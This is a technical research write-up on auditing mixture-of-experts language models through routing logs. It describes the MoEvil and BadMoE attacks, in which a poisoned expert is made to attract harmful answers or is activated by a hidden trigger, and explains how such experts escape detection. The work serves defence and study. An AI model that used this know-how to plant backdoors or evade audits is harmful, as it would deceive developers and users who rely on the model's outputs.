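| Write a threatening letter | 0 | 1 | 1 |

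Expert 7's score alone is a poor detector of harmful requests because the soap request scores higher than the threatening letter. Subtracting expert 3's score removes the effect of chemistry and separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly. The classifier therefore gives expert 7 a weight of +1 and expert 3 a weight of −1, although expert 3's average score is the same for harmful and harmless requests. Ranking experts by the size of their weights would make expert 3, a clean chemistry expert, look as suspicious as expert 7, which responds to harm.

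Experts in real models mix many signals. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into simpler features, to find which features best predict when each expert is selected. They grouped similar features into about 50 clusters. In one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, an expert's 20 most predictive features fell into 11.3 clusters on average, compared with 10.8 for OLMoE. An expert with a single speciality would have had all 20 in one cluster, while random assignment would have spread them over about 16.6. The method allowed each feature to belong to only one expert, which may have made the experts look more varied than they are. Still, if an expert handles many unrelated things, the harmfulness of a request could have only a small influence on whether the router selects that expert.

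### Router scores and the hidden state

The router calculates its scores from the hidden state, the vector x that represents the token at that layer. The scores therefore cannot contain any information that x lacks. For a classifier that adds up one layer's router scores with weights θ, this follows from rearranging the formula:

$$(x\cdot W_g)\cdot\theta = x\cdot(W_g\,\theta)$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the entries of x, so any such classifier is equivalent to one that uses the hidden state directly. With enough training data, the best hidden-state classifier for that layer must be at least as good.

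Similar router scores do not imply similar hidden states, because the router responds to only a small part of the hidden state x, as Ye and colleagues pointed out. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) adds that raising every score by the same amount changes neither the selection nor the softmax shares, so only seven independent directions in x can affect routing among Mixtral's eight experts. A log that records the selected experts but not the scores contains even less information about x. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) found that similar hidden states always gave similar router scores in five models, but very different hidden states sometimes did too.

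Lv and colleagues do not compare RouteScan with a classifier that uses hidden states. Yang and colleagues tested router scores against such a classifier on Qwen3-VL, and the router scores did slightly better. The hidden-state classifier had an overall error of 5.3%, compared with 4.4% for the router scores, and refused 9.5% of safe requests, compared with 5.5%. The two methods missed about the same number of unsafe requests.

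This is consistent with the mathematics because the hidden-state classifier used only the final layer, while the router-score classifier used every layer. Some information about harm may be present in the middle layers and fade by the end, as the computation shifts towards predicting the next word. Li and Zhou (2024) made a similar comparison in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, using DeepSeek-MoE's all-layer routing weights and its final hidden state to judge how similar sentences were. The two sets of judgements had a correlation of only 0.51, and combining the two methods worked better than using either alone. A fairer test of routing would compare it with the hidden states from the same layers.

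If an auditor can access hidden states, routing has no inherent advantage for recognising harmful requests, though it may still be convenient. RouteScan reveals less about users, and the router-score classifier for Qwen3-VL has only 6,145 parameters. Routing has a more distinctive use in finding a poisoned expert, because each log entry corresponds to a component that someone can inspect or remove.

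### False alarms when harm is rare

Both studies tested their classifiers on data in which harmful requests were common. In real traffic they may be very rare, and most flagged requests could then be harmless. The precision of a classifier is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. If π is the proportion of harmful requests, r is the share of them that the classifier detects and f is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags, then

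$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests, of which one in 1,000 is harmful. A classifier that detects 90% of harmful requests finds 90 of the 100. If it also flags 5% of harmless requests, it raises 4,995 false alarms. Its precision is then 90 out of 5,085, or about 1.8%. The table shows how precision changes with the other assumptions when detection stays at 90%.

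| Harmful requests | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5% | 94.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 15.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 47.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05% | 64.3% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes a similar calculation for systems that block fraud, and notes that AUROC stays the same however rare the attacks are. An AUROC of 0.99 therefore does not guarantee useful precision. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to how many wrong flags a moderator will see.

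The Qwen3-VL result also depends on how common unsafe requests are. The classifier cut error from 33.6% to 4.4% in a test where four-fifths of the categories were unsafe. If only one request in 1,000 were unsafe, the same formula would give an error of about 3% for the model alone and 5.5% with the classifier, because most errors would be needless refusals. Few providers would consider a needless refusal as bad as a harmful answer, so the classifier could still be worth using.

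The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic could be lower than these tests suggest, because benign prompts that closely resemble harmful ones are harder to classify than a typical request for a recipe. Providers can also check flagged requests again before acting on them. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a classifier that needs little compute, screens every conversation and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier, so that a false alarm at the first stage does not lead to a refusal. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a system of this kind refused only 0.05% of production traffic. For RouteScan, though, a second check that involved reading the prompts would reduce privacy. In the example, the auditor would read about 55 harmless prompts for every harmful one.

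The same arithmetic applies to experts. If one of OLMoE's 1,024 pairs is poisoned, a test that flags 5% of clean pairs would flag about 51 of them. Even with a 90% chance of catching the poisoned pair, the test's precision would again be below 2%. In a merged mixture where the investigator knows that one of four contributors supplied a poisoned expert, the same test has a precision of about 86%. Investigators can also run as many test queries as they like, which reduces false alarms due to chance but not those due to topic.

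### What a poisoned model might do to a request classifier

Neither Lv and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested a poisoned model or trained a classifier on one that was already poisoned. Good performance on clean models does not show how well a classifier would perform in either case.

If a poisoned expert attracted extra tokens from harmful prompts, a classifier trained on that model could learn to use that difference in routing. It might then recognise harmful requests more accurately than a classifier trained on a clean model, so its developer would have no reason to think anything was wrong.

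The output of a classifier trained before the poisoning might not change either, because altering an expert in the last layer does not affect the prefill log. Both classifiers also use only routing from the prompt, so they would miss poison that acts only on answer tokens. Routing in the prompt can be a poor guide to routing in the answer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon used nearly the same experts in the later layers of GPT-OSS-20B during prefill, but the routing diverged as the model generated its answer to the question.

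A trigger creates a different problem, because the request can be harmless. If someone asks for a summary of a film review that contains the trigger, a perfect classifier of harmful requests would let the request through, but the poisoned expert could still make the model give a false summary.

A direct test would be to train the same classifier on clean and poisoned copies of one model and check whether the poisoned expert's weight stands out. The test would need several copies of each, because weights also differ between clean models fine-tuned on different data.

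## The trace of an expert poisoned to attract harmful answers

A poisoned expert that attracts harmful answers should be easier to find in a routing log than other poisoned experts, because it works by changing the routing. The main example is MoEvil, an attack that Kim and colleagues presented in 2025 at ACSAC, a computer security conference. It makes the routers treat the opening of a harmful answer like the expert's own task, so they send the first few tokens to that expert. The change in routing was large but brief, and the researchers found it by comparing the mixture with a clean one, which an auditor would not have.

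### How much harm the expert caused

Kim and colleagues merged four experts, specialising in mathematics, programming, commonsense reasoning and biomedical questions, into a single mixture-of-experts model. They did this with two small open models, making one set of experts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and another from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the main experiments, the router selected two experts for each token. The researchers kept the experts' weights fixed during merging and trained the routers on 5,000 examples, with 1,000 from each speciality and 1,000 general instructions.

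They then rebuilt the mixtures with a poisoned mathematics expert in place of the clean one. In the Llama mixture, the harmfulness score rose from 0.58 to 79.42, or from 3 harmful answers to 413 across the 520 harmful queries. In the Qwen mixture, it rose from 2.50 to 64.04.

Ordinary performance hardly changed. The study measures it by averaging the mixture's scores on the four specialities, each taken as a percentage of what the clean specialist scores alone. This average rose from 95.66 to 96.41 for Llama and fell from 97.71 to 95.15 for Qwen. Most of the fall for Qwen came from programming, where the score dropped from 70.12 to 63.41. A developer who saw that drop might attribute it to the merging.

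Cruder poisoning was less effective. The Llama expert described earlier, which scored 96.73 alone, raised the mixture's score to only 0.77. But another crude version, trained to imitate harmful answers, scored 96.15 alone and 51.92 in the mixture. It was not designed to attract tokens, and its makers did not report how the routers treated it. A mixture might therefore answer half of all harmful queries without showing the trace that MoEvil leaves, so the absence of that trace does not rule out a poisoned expert.

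The table gives the harmfulness scores for MoEvil under four routing arrangements.

| Routing | Llama, clean | Llama, poisoned | Qwen, clean | Qwen, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts per token | 0.58 | 79.42 | 2.50 | 64.04 |
| Two experts per token, no load balancing | 0.58 | 65.00 | 1.92 | 56.54 |
| One expert per token, chosen by sampling | 0 | 32.88 | 1.92 | 85.77 |
| All four experts for every token | 0.19 | 64.04 | 1.92 | 76.92 |

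The arrangement also determines which measurements could reveal the expert. When all four experts process every token, each has a selection rate of 100%, so only the gate weights can show that one of them has gained influence. Kim and colleagues report that, with sampling, training makes the selection nearly uniform, and they attribute the low Llama score to this. If they are right, the poisoned expert processes about a quarter of the tokens in any text, and its harm contrast should be close to zero even though a third of the answers are harmful. Their explanation does not account for Qwen, which had its highest score under the same arrangement.

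Adding clean experts weakened the attack. The Llama mixture's score was 79.42 with four experts and 54.62 with six. Of the clean experts, the programming expert seems to have drawn the most tokens away from the poisoned one. A three-expert mixture without it scored 82.69, while one made up of the programming, biomedical and poisoned experts scored 69.42.

The harm also varied with the poisoned expert's speciality. A poisoned programming expert gave the Llama mixture a score of 90.38, compared with 15.38 for a reasoning expert and 4.62 for a biomedical expert. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because mathematics and programming answers contain explanations in prose, as harmful answers do. The reasoning and biomedical experts had learned to answer with a single letter. An auditor with limited time could therefore start with the experts that write explanations.

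### What changed in the routing

For the Llama mixture, Kim and colleagues measured the poisoned expert's mean gate weight on the first four tokens of harmful answers. The mean was above 0.33 in 11 of the 28 layers, compared with the 0.25 expected if the routers used the four experts equally. It was well above the clean mathematics expert's, and rose most in the middle layers and a few upper ones.

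The rise was also concentrated at the start of the answer. The poisoned expert's gate weight was much higher than the clean expert's for roughly the first ten tokens, but only slightly higher after that. A brief rise can be enough to produce a harmful answer because a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses. Once an answer begins with words like "Sure, here's how", the model tends to continue in the same way, even if the routers favour clean experts for the rest.

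Kim and colleagues add that a gate weight above 0.33 guarantees that a top-2 router selects the expert. This is true for a single token if the softmax covers all four experts. An expert misses the top two only if at least two others have weights at least as large as its own. If its weight were above one third, those three weights would add up to more than 1, which is impossible because softmax weights sum to 1.

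However, the claim does not fit these mixtures, which apply the softmax after the router has picked its top two experts. Any gate weight above zero therefore shows that the router selected the expert, so one third has no special meaning.

The guarantee also fails for an average over tokens. If an expert has a gate weight of 0.68 on half of the tokens and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.34, although the router selected it only half the time. Since no gate weight can exceed 1, all that follows is that the selection rate p is at least as high as the mean gate weight w:

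$$p_{\ell,i}\ \ge\ w_{\ell,i}$$

A mean of 0.34 is therefore compatible with almost any selection rate from 34% to 100%, a range that includes the 50% expected if the routers used all experts evenly. The measurement shows that the expert gained influence, but not that the routers always selected it. A log of the selections would show how often they did.

It is also unclear which answers the clean mixture's figures come from. That mixture gave only three harmful answers to the 520 queries. If the comparison used its refusals instead, part of the gap reflects the different opening words of refusals and harmful answers. A fairer comparison would give both mixtures the same prewritten harmful openings, as Fayyaz and colleagues did with whole answers. The two crude experts were just as harmful alone but did less damage in the mixture, so the rise would probably remain, though it could be smaller.

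### Signs an auditor could look for

These measurements suggest what to look for in a suspect mixture. The table shows invented gate weights, averaged over the middle layers, for answers to harmful queries and for bread recipes. "Early" means the first four tokens of the answer and "late" means the rest.

| Expert | Mathematics solutions | Recipes, early | Recipes, late | Harmful, early | Harmful, late |
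|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Programming | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Biomedical | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The mathematics expert has almost as much weight at the start of a harmful answer as it has on mathematics, although the answer contains no mathematics. This is a task mismatch, meaning an expert processes a lot of text from outside its stated speciality. The weight then falls back to 0.24, close to its value on recipes.

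#### Task mismatch in clean mixtures

Mismatch alone is weak evidence of poisoning, because clean mixtures show it too. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) examined a mixture of four experts made from Llama-2 7B: one each for mathematics, code and Wikipedia, and the original model as a generalist. Without load balancing, the routers relied heavily on the mathematics expert whatever the task, and hardly used the code expert. With load balancing, the code expert dominated on both code and mathematics. Primary-school arithmetic problems went mostly to the code and generalist experts, while commonsense reasoning questions relied about equally on the mathematics expert and the generalist.

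An auditor who treated every mismatch as suspicious would therefore have flagged the clean mathematics expert in one version of this mixture and the clean code expert in the other.

Some other mixtures match text to experts' specialities more closely. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, combined an expert trained on public web text with seven trained on separate collections, such as news, code and academic papers. The routers tended to send text to the matching expert, though they also used the public one often. This is partly because each expert's row in the router's matrix starts out as a numerical summary of typical text from its speciality.

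Task mismatch would be stronger evidence in such a mixture. But in FlexOlmo each contributor also trains the router row for its own expert, so a malicious contributor would have more control over routing than the attacker in MoEvil, who never modifies the routers.

#### Comparing early and late tokens

The auditor can correct for an expert's usual habits by measuring them on harmless answers. If ḡ is an expert's mean gate weight, a suitable score is

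$$D_{\ell,i}=\left[\bar g^{\,\text{early}}_{\ell,i}-\bar g^{\,\text{late}}_{\ell,i}\right]_{\text{harmful}}-\left[\bar g^{\,\text{early}}_{\ell,i}-\bar g^{\,\text{late}}_{\ell,i}\right]_{\text{harmless}}$$

In the table, the mathematics expert's weight is 0.18 higher at the start of harmful answers than later, and 0.01 lower at the start of recipes, so its score is 0.19. The other three score between −0.07 and −0.06. A clean expert that the routers favour for all prose would score about zero, because its weight would be high throughout. A clean expert that handles the stock phrases at the start of any helpful answer would also score about zero, because its weight would be higher at the start of recipes too.

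This score could miss a poisoned expert because harmful answers and helpful harmless ones often begin with the same words. The routers could still treat the two openings differently, since each token's hidden state also reflects the query. But the attack might make the routers send the opening of any helpful answer to the mathematics expert. Its early weight on recipes would then also be about 0.42, and both D and the harm contrast would be close to zero. The routing would still not match the expert's speciality, so an auditor should check for that mismatch too. Kim and colleagues did not report the poisoned expert's routing on harmless answers, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

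#### Agreement across layers

In a merged mixture, the auditor can average D over the layers to get one score per contributor. A high score in a single layer could easily be due to chance. If each layer independently had a 5% chance of flagging a clean expert, at least 11 of 28 layers would flag it about once in 20 million tries.

That figure greatly overstates the evidence, because real layers are not independent. Every layer processes the same tokens, and one layer's output influences the routing in the next. Kim and colleagues think that the modest increases in the later layers were probably carried over from the middle ones. The harmfulness score was still 75.38 when they confined the attack to the middle layers, but zero when they confined it to the later layers. The auditor could therefore examine the middle layers first, and should treat a rise that continues into later layers as little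 additional evidence.

Shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels gives a more realistic chance level, as long as the auditor shuffles them among whole answers. Each answer then keeps its routing from all the layers, so the shuffled scores preserve the dependence between layers.

### How averaging hides the trace

An auditor who averages over whole answers could miss the rise altogether. Suppose the routers normally select the mathematics expert for half of all tokens, but select it for every one of the first four tokens of a harmful answer. The harmful answers that Kim and colleagues used to build the attack averaged about 122 tokens. Over an answer of that length, the selection rate would be

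$$\frac{4\times1.0+118\times0.5}{122}\approx0.516$$

The rate doubles on the tokens that matter but rises by only 0.016 over the whole answer. If the rise occurred in only 11 of the 28 layers, the average over all layers would increase by 0.006.

The measured rise depends heavily on how many tokens the auditor includes:

| Tokens included | Rise in selection rate |
|---|---|
| First 4 | 0.50 |
| First 10 | 0.20 |
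| First 40 | 0.05 |
| All 122 | 0.016 |

Clean experts can also show small harm contrasts. Siddiky found a modest separation between the routing of harmful and benign prompts in Mixtral, which nobody is known to have tampered with. Mixtral is not a merged mixture, and with ten prompts per group the separation could easily be due to chance. Still, a contrast of only 0.016 would be weak evidence that an expert is poisoned.

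Collecting more answers reduces random error but does not remove bias. If an expert's selection rate over a whole answer varies between answers with a standard deviation of 0.05, the auditor would need about 170 harmful and 170 harmless answers for a difference of 0.016 to be three times its standard error. For the first four tokens, 18 answers of each kind would be enough, even if the rate varied between answers as much as possible. However, a little extra arithmetic in the harmless answers could create enough bias to hide the effect.

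The auditor will not know in advance how long the rise lasts, but can avoid choosing a cut-off by plotting the gate weight at each token position, as Kim and colleagues did. The plot also shows whether the weight jumps at the first token or drifts upwards through the answer, as it might if the topic were the cause.

A monitor that logs only the prompt, like those of Lv and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues, would miss this rise. It might correctly classify the query as harmful, but it would give no evidence about which expert then processes the answer.

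Some poisoned experts could still leave a trace in how the prompt is routed. Kim and colleagues also tried a version that made the harmful queries, not the answers, resemble the expert's task. The mixture scored 55.19, so this version was weaker but still dangerous. They did not report its routing, but the rise should appear partly or mainly in the prefill log. Harmful queries averaged 14 tokens, so averaging over the whole prompt would dilute the rise much less. An auditor should therefore log both prefill and decoding.

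### Working without a clean mixture

The hardest part is establishing a baseline for normal routing. Kim and colleagues had one because they trained a clean mathematics expert themselves and merged it with the same three other experts. An auditor has only the expert that the contributor published. A gate weight of 0.42 on early tokens could be an alarming rise from 0.20, or it could be how the routers would treat any mathematics expert in that mixture.

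Auditors of a model that someone has fine-tuned as a whole can often compare it with the original. In their separate work on harmful fine-tuning, Kim and colleagues defined the drift in routing on a harmful query x as

$$d(x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(r_{\text{original}}(x)\,\|\,r_{\text{tuned}}(x)\big)$$

where r is the set of routing probabilities for all the experts in a layer. This measure would suit MoEvil badly, because they calculated it on the last token of the query, before the answer begins. It also combines all the experts into one number, so it could not identify the poisoned one.

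For a merged mixture, the auditor has to find a substitute for the clean version.

#### Other experts in the same mixture

The easiest option is to compare the suspect expert with its neighbours. This requires no other model, and all the experts share the same routers and test queries. The gate weights for each token add up to 1, so if one expert gains weight on early tokens, the combined weight of the others must fall.

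Clean experts don't start out with equal weight. When Kim and colleagues removed load balancing, the clean programming expert dominated the mixture. Ranking the experts by their weight on harmful answers could therefore put a clean one first. Comparing their values of D is safer, because D measures each expert against its own baseline. But with only four experts in the mixture, it is hard to judge how unusual the highest value is.

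#### The expert's stated task

The auditor could instead compare the expert's routing with its description. If a contributor calls a model a mathematics expert, the routers should send it mostly mathematics. This expectation often fails even in the clean mixture in *Branch-Train-MiX*.

It would also be least useful for the poisoned programming expert, which did more harm than the mathematics one in these experiments. Routers may use a clean programming expert for many kinds of text anyway, so heavy use of a poisoned one on harmful answers would hardly look strange. An attacker also writes the expert's description, and could describe it as a general assistant so that no text counts as a mismatch.

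#### A rebuilt mixture

The best substitute is probably to rebuild the mixture with a different expert in place of the suspect expert. For a mathematics expert, the replacement could be a trusted mathematics model fine-tuned from the same base model. The auditor would retrain the routers in the same way, give both mixtures the same harmful and harmless openings, and compare the two experts' gate weights at each position.

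Rebuilding the mixture can take little compute if the experts stay fixed, since the MoEvil study trained its routers for a single pass over 5,000 examples. Checking all four contributors would take four rebuilds. Each rebuild requires the other experts, the routers' training data and details of how the experts were merged, which the mixture's developer should have but an outside auditor may not.

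The result could still mislead, because the replacement will have learned from different data and the routers may turn out differently each time they are trained. Building each version several times would show how much the routers vary. For example, if the suspect's early gate weight is 0.42, 0.40 and 0.43 in three builds, while the replacement's is 0.22, 0.27 and 0.20, the difference is unlikely to come from chance in the routers' training. It could still reflect a harmless difference between the two experts, which trying a second trusted replacement would help to rule out.

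If no trusted specialist exists, the auditor could use the base model's own feed-forward networks as the baseline. These are easy to obtain, but the routers would probably send them less mathematics than they would send a specialist, so they are a poorer baseline for a mathematics expert.

The replacement must also cover everything the contributor supplied. The mixtures in *Branch-Train-MiX* average the attention layers of all the contributed models, so a poisoned model affects the mixture through those layers as well as through its expert. An auditor who replaced only the expert would leave this influence in the supposedly clean version, and the comparison would understate the difference.

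In FlexOlmo, a user can remove an expert without retraining by deleting it and its row in the router's matrix. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but changed little on unrelated tasks. Removing a suspected expert this way would show whether the harmful answers depend on it, but would not supply the missing routing baseline. The removed expert has no gate weight to compare, and the remaining experts' weights rise simply because they divide its share.

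An auditor who has the contributed models can also test each one alone on harmful queries, which is simpler than any of these comparisons. Routing analysis is more useful to someone who has only the finished mixture, but that person will also find it hardest to rebuild a mixture.

### Whether anyone has tested detection

No published study appears to have tested whether routing can identify the poisoned expert in a merged mixture. Kim and colleagues used routing to explain why their attack worked, and the defences they tested aim to reduce the harm, not to find its source. Newer defences address other threats. *SEAL* (2026), a defence for models with shared experts, was tested on four models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, but only against direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks.

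A suitable experiment would be fairly small. Researchers could build 40 mixtures like those in the MoEvil study, put one poisoned expert in a random position in 20 of them, and give the routing logs to analysts who don't know which mixtures are poisoned. With four experts per mixture, random guessing would identify the poisoned expert in about 5 of the 20 poisoned mixtures. The 20 clean mixtures would show how often each score raises a false alarm.

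The experiment should vary the speciality of the poisoned expert, because a method that works for mathematics might fail for programming. Some of the poisoned experts should also be the crude kind that scored 51.92 in the Llama mixture, because nobody has reported whether the routers send that expert extra tokens. If they don't, a search for attraction would miss a mixture that gives harmful answers to about half of harmful queries.

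## When the poisoned expert is rarely selected

The poisoned expert in MoEvil processes tokens from ordinary harmful answers, so anyone with a set of harmful queries can observe it. This doesn't work for Wang and colleagues' BadMoE attack, because the model answers normally until someone sends a prompt containing a two-token trigger. BadMoE puts the hidden behaviour in two experts that the router selects relatively rarely on the attacker's chosen task, and the trigger makes the router select at least one of them. Detection therefore depends on how much traffic an investigator must log before the trigger appears, and on whether a single unusual selection is enough to raise a useful alarm.

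### What the attack does

Wang and colleagues tested BadMoE on Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. They put the trigger in only 1% of the fine-tuning examples, compared with half in the BadSwitch experiments, and changed the answers to those examples to the ones the attacker wants. After this training, the trigger can make the model label a negative film review as positive, for example, or a business story as sports, or a cheerful tweet as angry. On general instructions, it makes the model either open its answer with an insult or refuse to help. The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts on which the attack worked, averaged over three training runs.

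| Task | Mixtral | OLMoE | DeepSeek-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST-2) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 98.3 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| News topics | 99.6 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Emotions in tweets | 61.6 | 76.3 | 92.6 |
| Insults | 97.8 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Refusals | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

The attack was much less reliable on tweets, where results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18 to 20 percentage points in Mixtral and OLMoE. Without the trigger, the poisoned models performed about as well as harmlessly fine-tuned ones. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in 11 of the 12 classification comparisons, and in the other the poisoned model did better.

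None of these tasks involves a harmful request, so sorting queries into harmful and benign may never expose the altered experts. The refusal version could make a model look safer, because a harmfulness classifier would count every triggered refusal as safe.

Comparing the router's behaviour on prompts with the trigger and on the same prompts without it would expose the poisoned experts. Wang and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew the trigger.

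### Routing with and without the trigger

They ran 500 instructions twice, once with the trigger and once without, and logged the layer that held the altered experts. In the table, output size is the typical magnitude of the numbers an expert returns when the router selects it. The even rate is how often the router would select each expert if it used them all equally.

| Altered expert | Even rate | Selection rate without trigger | Selection rate with trigger | Output size without trigger | Output size with trigger |
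|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, 5 | 25% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Mixtral, 7 | 25% | 22.4% | 21.0% | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| OLMoE, 7 | 12.5% | 1.9% | 7.8% | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| OLMoE, 14 | 12.5% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 22 | 9.4% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 45 | 9.4% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 0.30 | 4.57 |

In each model, most of the change is in one of the two experts. The router selects OLMoE's expert 7 about four times as often when the trigger is present, and the output of DeepSeek-MoE's expert 45 becomes about 15 times as large. In Mixtral the changes in selection are small, and the router selects expert 7 slightly less often.

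The Mixtral experts process about a fifth of all tokens even without the trigger, so "rarely selected" describes them poorly. Mixtral has only eight experts per layer and selects two per token, so few of its experts could be called idle. The term fits experts in OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE better.

These rates are averages over every token in the prompt, which dilutes the effect of a two-token trigger. If both trigger tokens go to an otherwise idle expert, its selection rate rises by 5 percentage points on a 40-token prompt but only 0.5 points on a 400-token prompt.

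In each of the three models, the router sent at least one trigger token to at least one altered expert in all 200 triggered instructions and all 600 triggered news items. This is a demanding test for OLMoE, where two ordinary tokens would pass about 4% of the time at the selection rates in the table. It is a weak test for Mixtral, where any two tokens would pass about 71% of the time if the router used all experts evenly and treated each token independently.

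Wang and colleagues also considered a curious user who looks for anomalies in expert use. They gave this user an unrealistic advantage by putting the trigger in all 800 of the user's film reviews. The altered experts were still selected less often than the median expert in their layer. Wang and colleagues conclude that total use does not reliably distinguish altered experts from unaltered ones.

That is true if a user ranks the experts against each other, but it is better to compare each expert with its own usual rate. The trigger quadruples the use of OLMoE's expert 7, although the expert stays below the even rate. An investigator who had triggered prompts could easily see this increase, but such prompts are hard to get.

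### Low use is relative to a task

An investigator who doesn't know the trigger might instead list the least-used experts and examine those. Wang and colleagues encourage this idea by calling the altered experts "dormant" in the April 2025 version of their paper. In the latest version, they more accurately describe these experts as underused on the target task.

Their test on OLMoE shows how much an expert's selection rate depends on the task. They chose two experts that the router used little on general instructions but more than any others in the layer on conversations to be summarised. The selection rate of expert 27, mentioned earlier, was 4.5% on instructions and 72% on conversations. For expert 10, the rates were 9.9% and 55%. Expert 10 ranked 35th of 64 on instructions, so a list of the least-used experts would probably have left it out.

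Heavy use did not reveal the two experts either. The poisoned model summarised conversations as well as a clean one, scoring 35.07 against 34.89 on word overlap with human summaries. The trigger still produced the insult on 499 of 500 instructions. An altered expert can therefore process most of the tokens in a user's daily work without any visible effect.

An attacker can also poison heavily used experts. When Wang and colleagues altered the most-used experts in the layer instead of low-use ones, the trigger worked on 100% of news items in Mixtral and 97% in OLMoE. For insults, the figures were 85% and 95%. Altering low-use experts worked better in three of these four comparisons, but a search limited to them would miss an attacker who accepted a slightly lower success rate.

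Such a search would also turn up many clean experts. Experts in the same model can process vastly different numbers of tokens, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* measures this imbalance in a clean research model with 8,192 experts. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all experts process the same number of tokens and approaches 1 when a single expert processes them all. The coefficient was 0.56 in the first layer and 0.29 in the last. Light use was not unusual, but only three experts processed no tokens at all in 50 batches of text.

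### Waiting for a trigger to appear

An investigator who logs live traffic might eventually record a triggered request. If a proportion p of requests contain the trigger, and requests are independent, the chance that none of n requests contains it is

$$P(\text{no trigger in } n \text{ requests})=(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

To have a 95% chance of recording at least one, the investigator needs this to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

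$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger, the investigator must log about 300,000 requests. Logging 100,000 would leave a 37% chance of missing it.

| Share of requests with the trigger | Requests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
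| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The first row applies to BadMoE's training data, 1% of which contained the trigger. If a contributor had published that data, someone who read 300 random examples would very probably find a poisoned one. This check is impossible if the attacker publishes only the weights.

The same rule limits what a clean test result can prove. Wang and colleagues ran 2,464 ordinary inputs without the trigger through the poisoned models, including computer code, long reports and text in 15 languages. OLMoE and Mixtral never produced the planted insult, and DeepSeek-MoE produced it once. With no cases in 2,464 inputs, the true rate for OLMoE and Mixtral could still be as high as 3/2,464, or about one in 820. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would produce the insult by accident in more than a thousand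 of them.

For an investigator's own test prompts, p may be exactly zero, in which case no number of prompts is enough. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because Mixtral's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token sequences, and an investigator would not know that the trigger has two tokens. The formula also assumes that triggers arrive at random at a steady rate, but an attacker who wants to corrupt one particular summary could send the trigger only once.

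Triggered requests can also go unnoticed in a log that records them. A log of 300,000 requests would contain about three with the trigger, or six trigger tokens in total. If the average request has 100 tokens, the log would hold 30 million tokens, and those six would raise an expert's selection rate from 0.3% to 0.30002% at most.

### Detecting a higher selection rate

Suppose the investigator has two groups of requests and suspects that one contains more triggers, perhaps because it comes from a customer who has complained about strange answers. A poisoned expert's selection rate might be 0.1% in one group and 0.2% in the other. Even though the rate is twice as high in the second group, the expert is selected so rarely that the difference could be due to chance.

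The investigator must also test every layer-expert pair, since any could be poisoned. The Bonferroni correction keeps the risk of even one false positive in the whole search below 5% by dividing the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests (1,024 in OLMoE). A pair is then flagged only if its p-value is below about 0.00005.

The number of independent observations needed in each group is approximately

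$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The value z_α sets how extreme a difference must be to count, and is 4.06 for a two-sided test at the corrected level. The value z_β sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 1.28 for a power of 90%. The sum of the two, squared, is about 28.5. For rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the formula gives

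$$n\approx\frac{28.5\times(0.000999+0.001996)}{0.001^2}\approx 85{,}000$$

Testing a single pair chosen in advance would take about 31,000 observations per group, so searching all 1,024 pairs nearly triples the requirement. After that, additional pairs cost little. GLM-5 has 19,200 pairs, almost 19 times as many as OLMoE, but the requirement would only rise to about 107,000. The rarity of the expert and the size of the difference matter far more:

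| Selection rates compared | Independent observations per group (1,024 pairs) |
|---|---|
| 12.5% and 25% | 540 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 85,000 |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 860,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.11% | 6 million |

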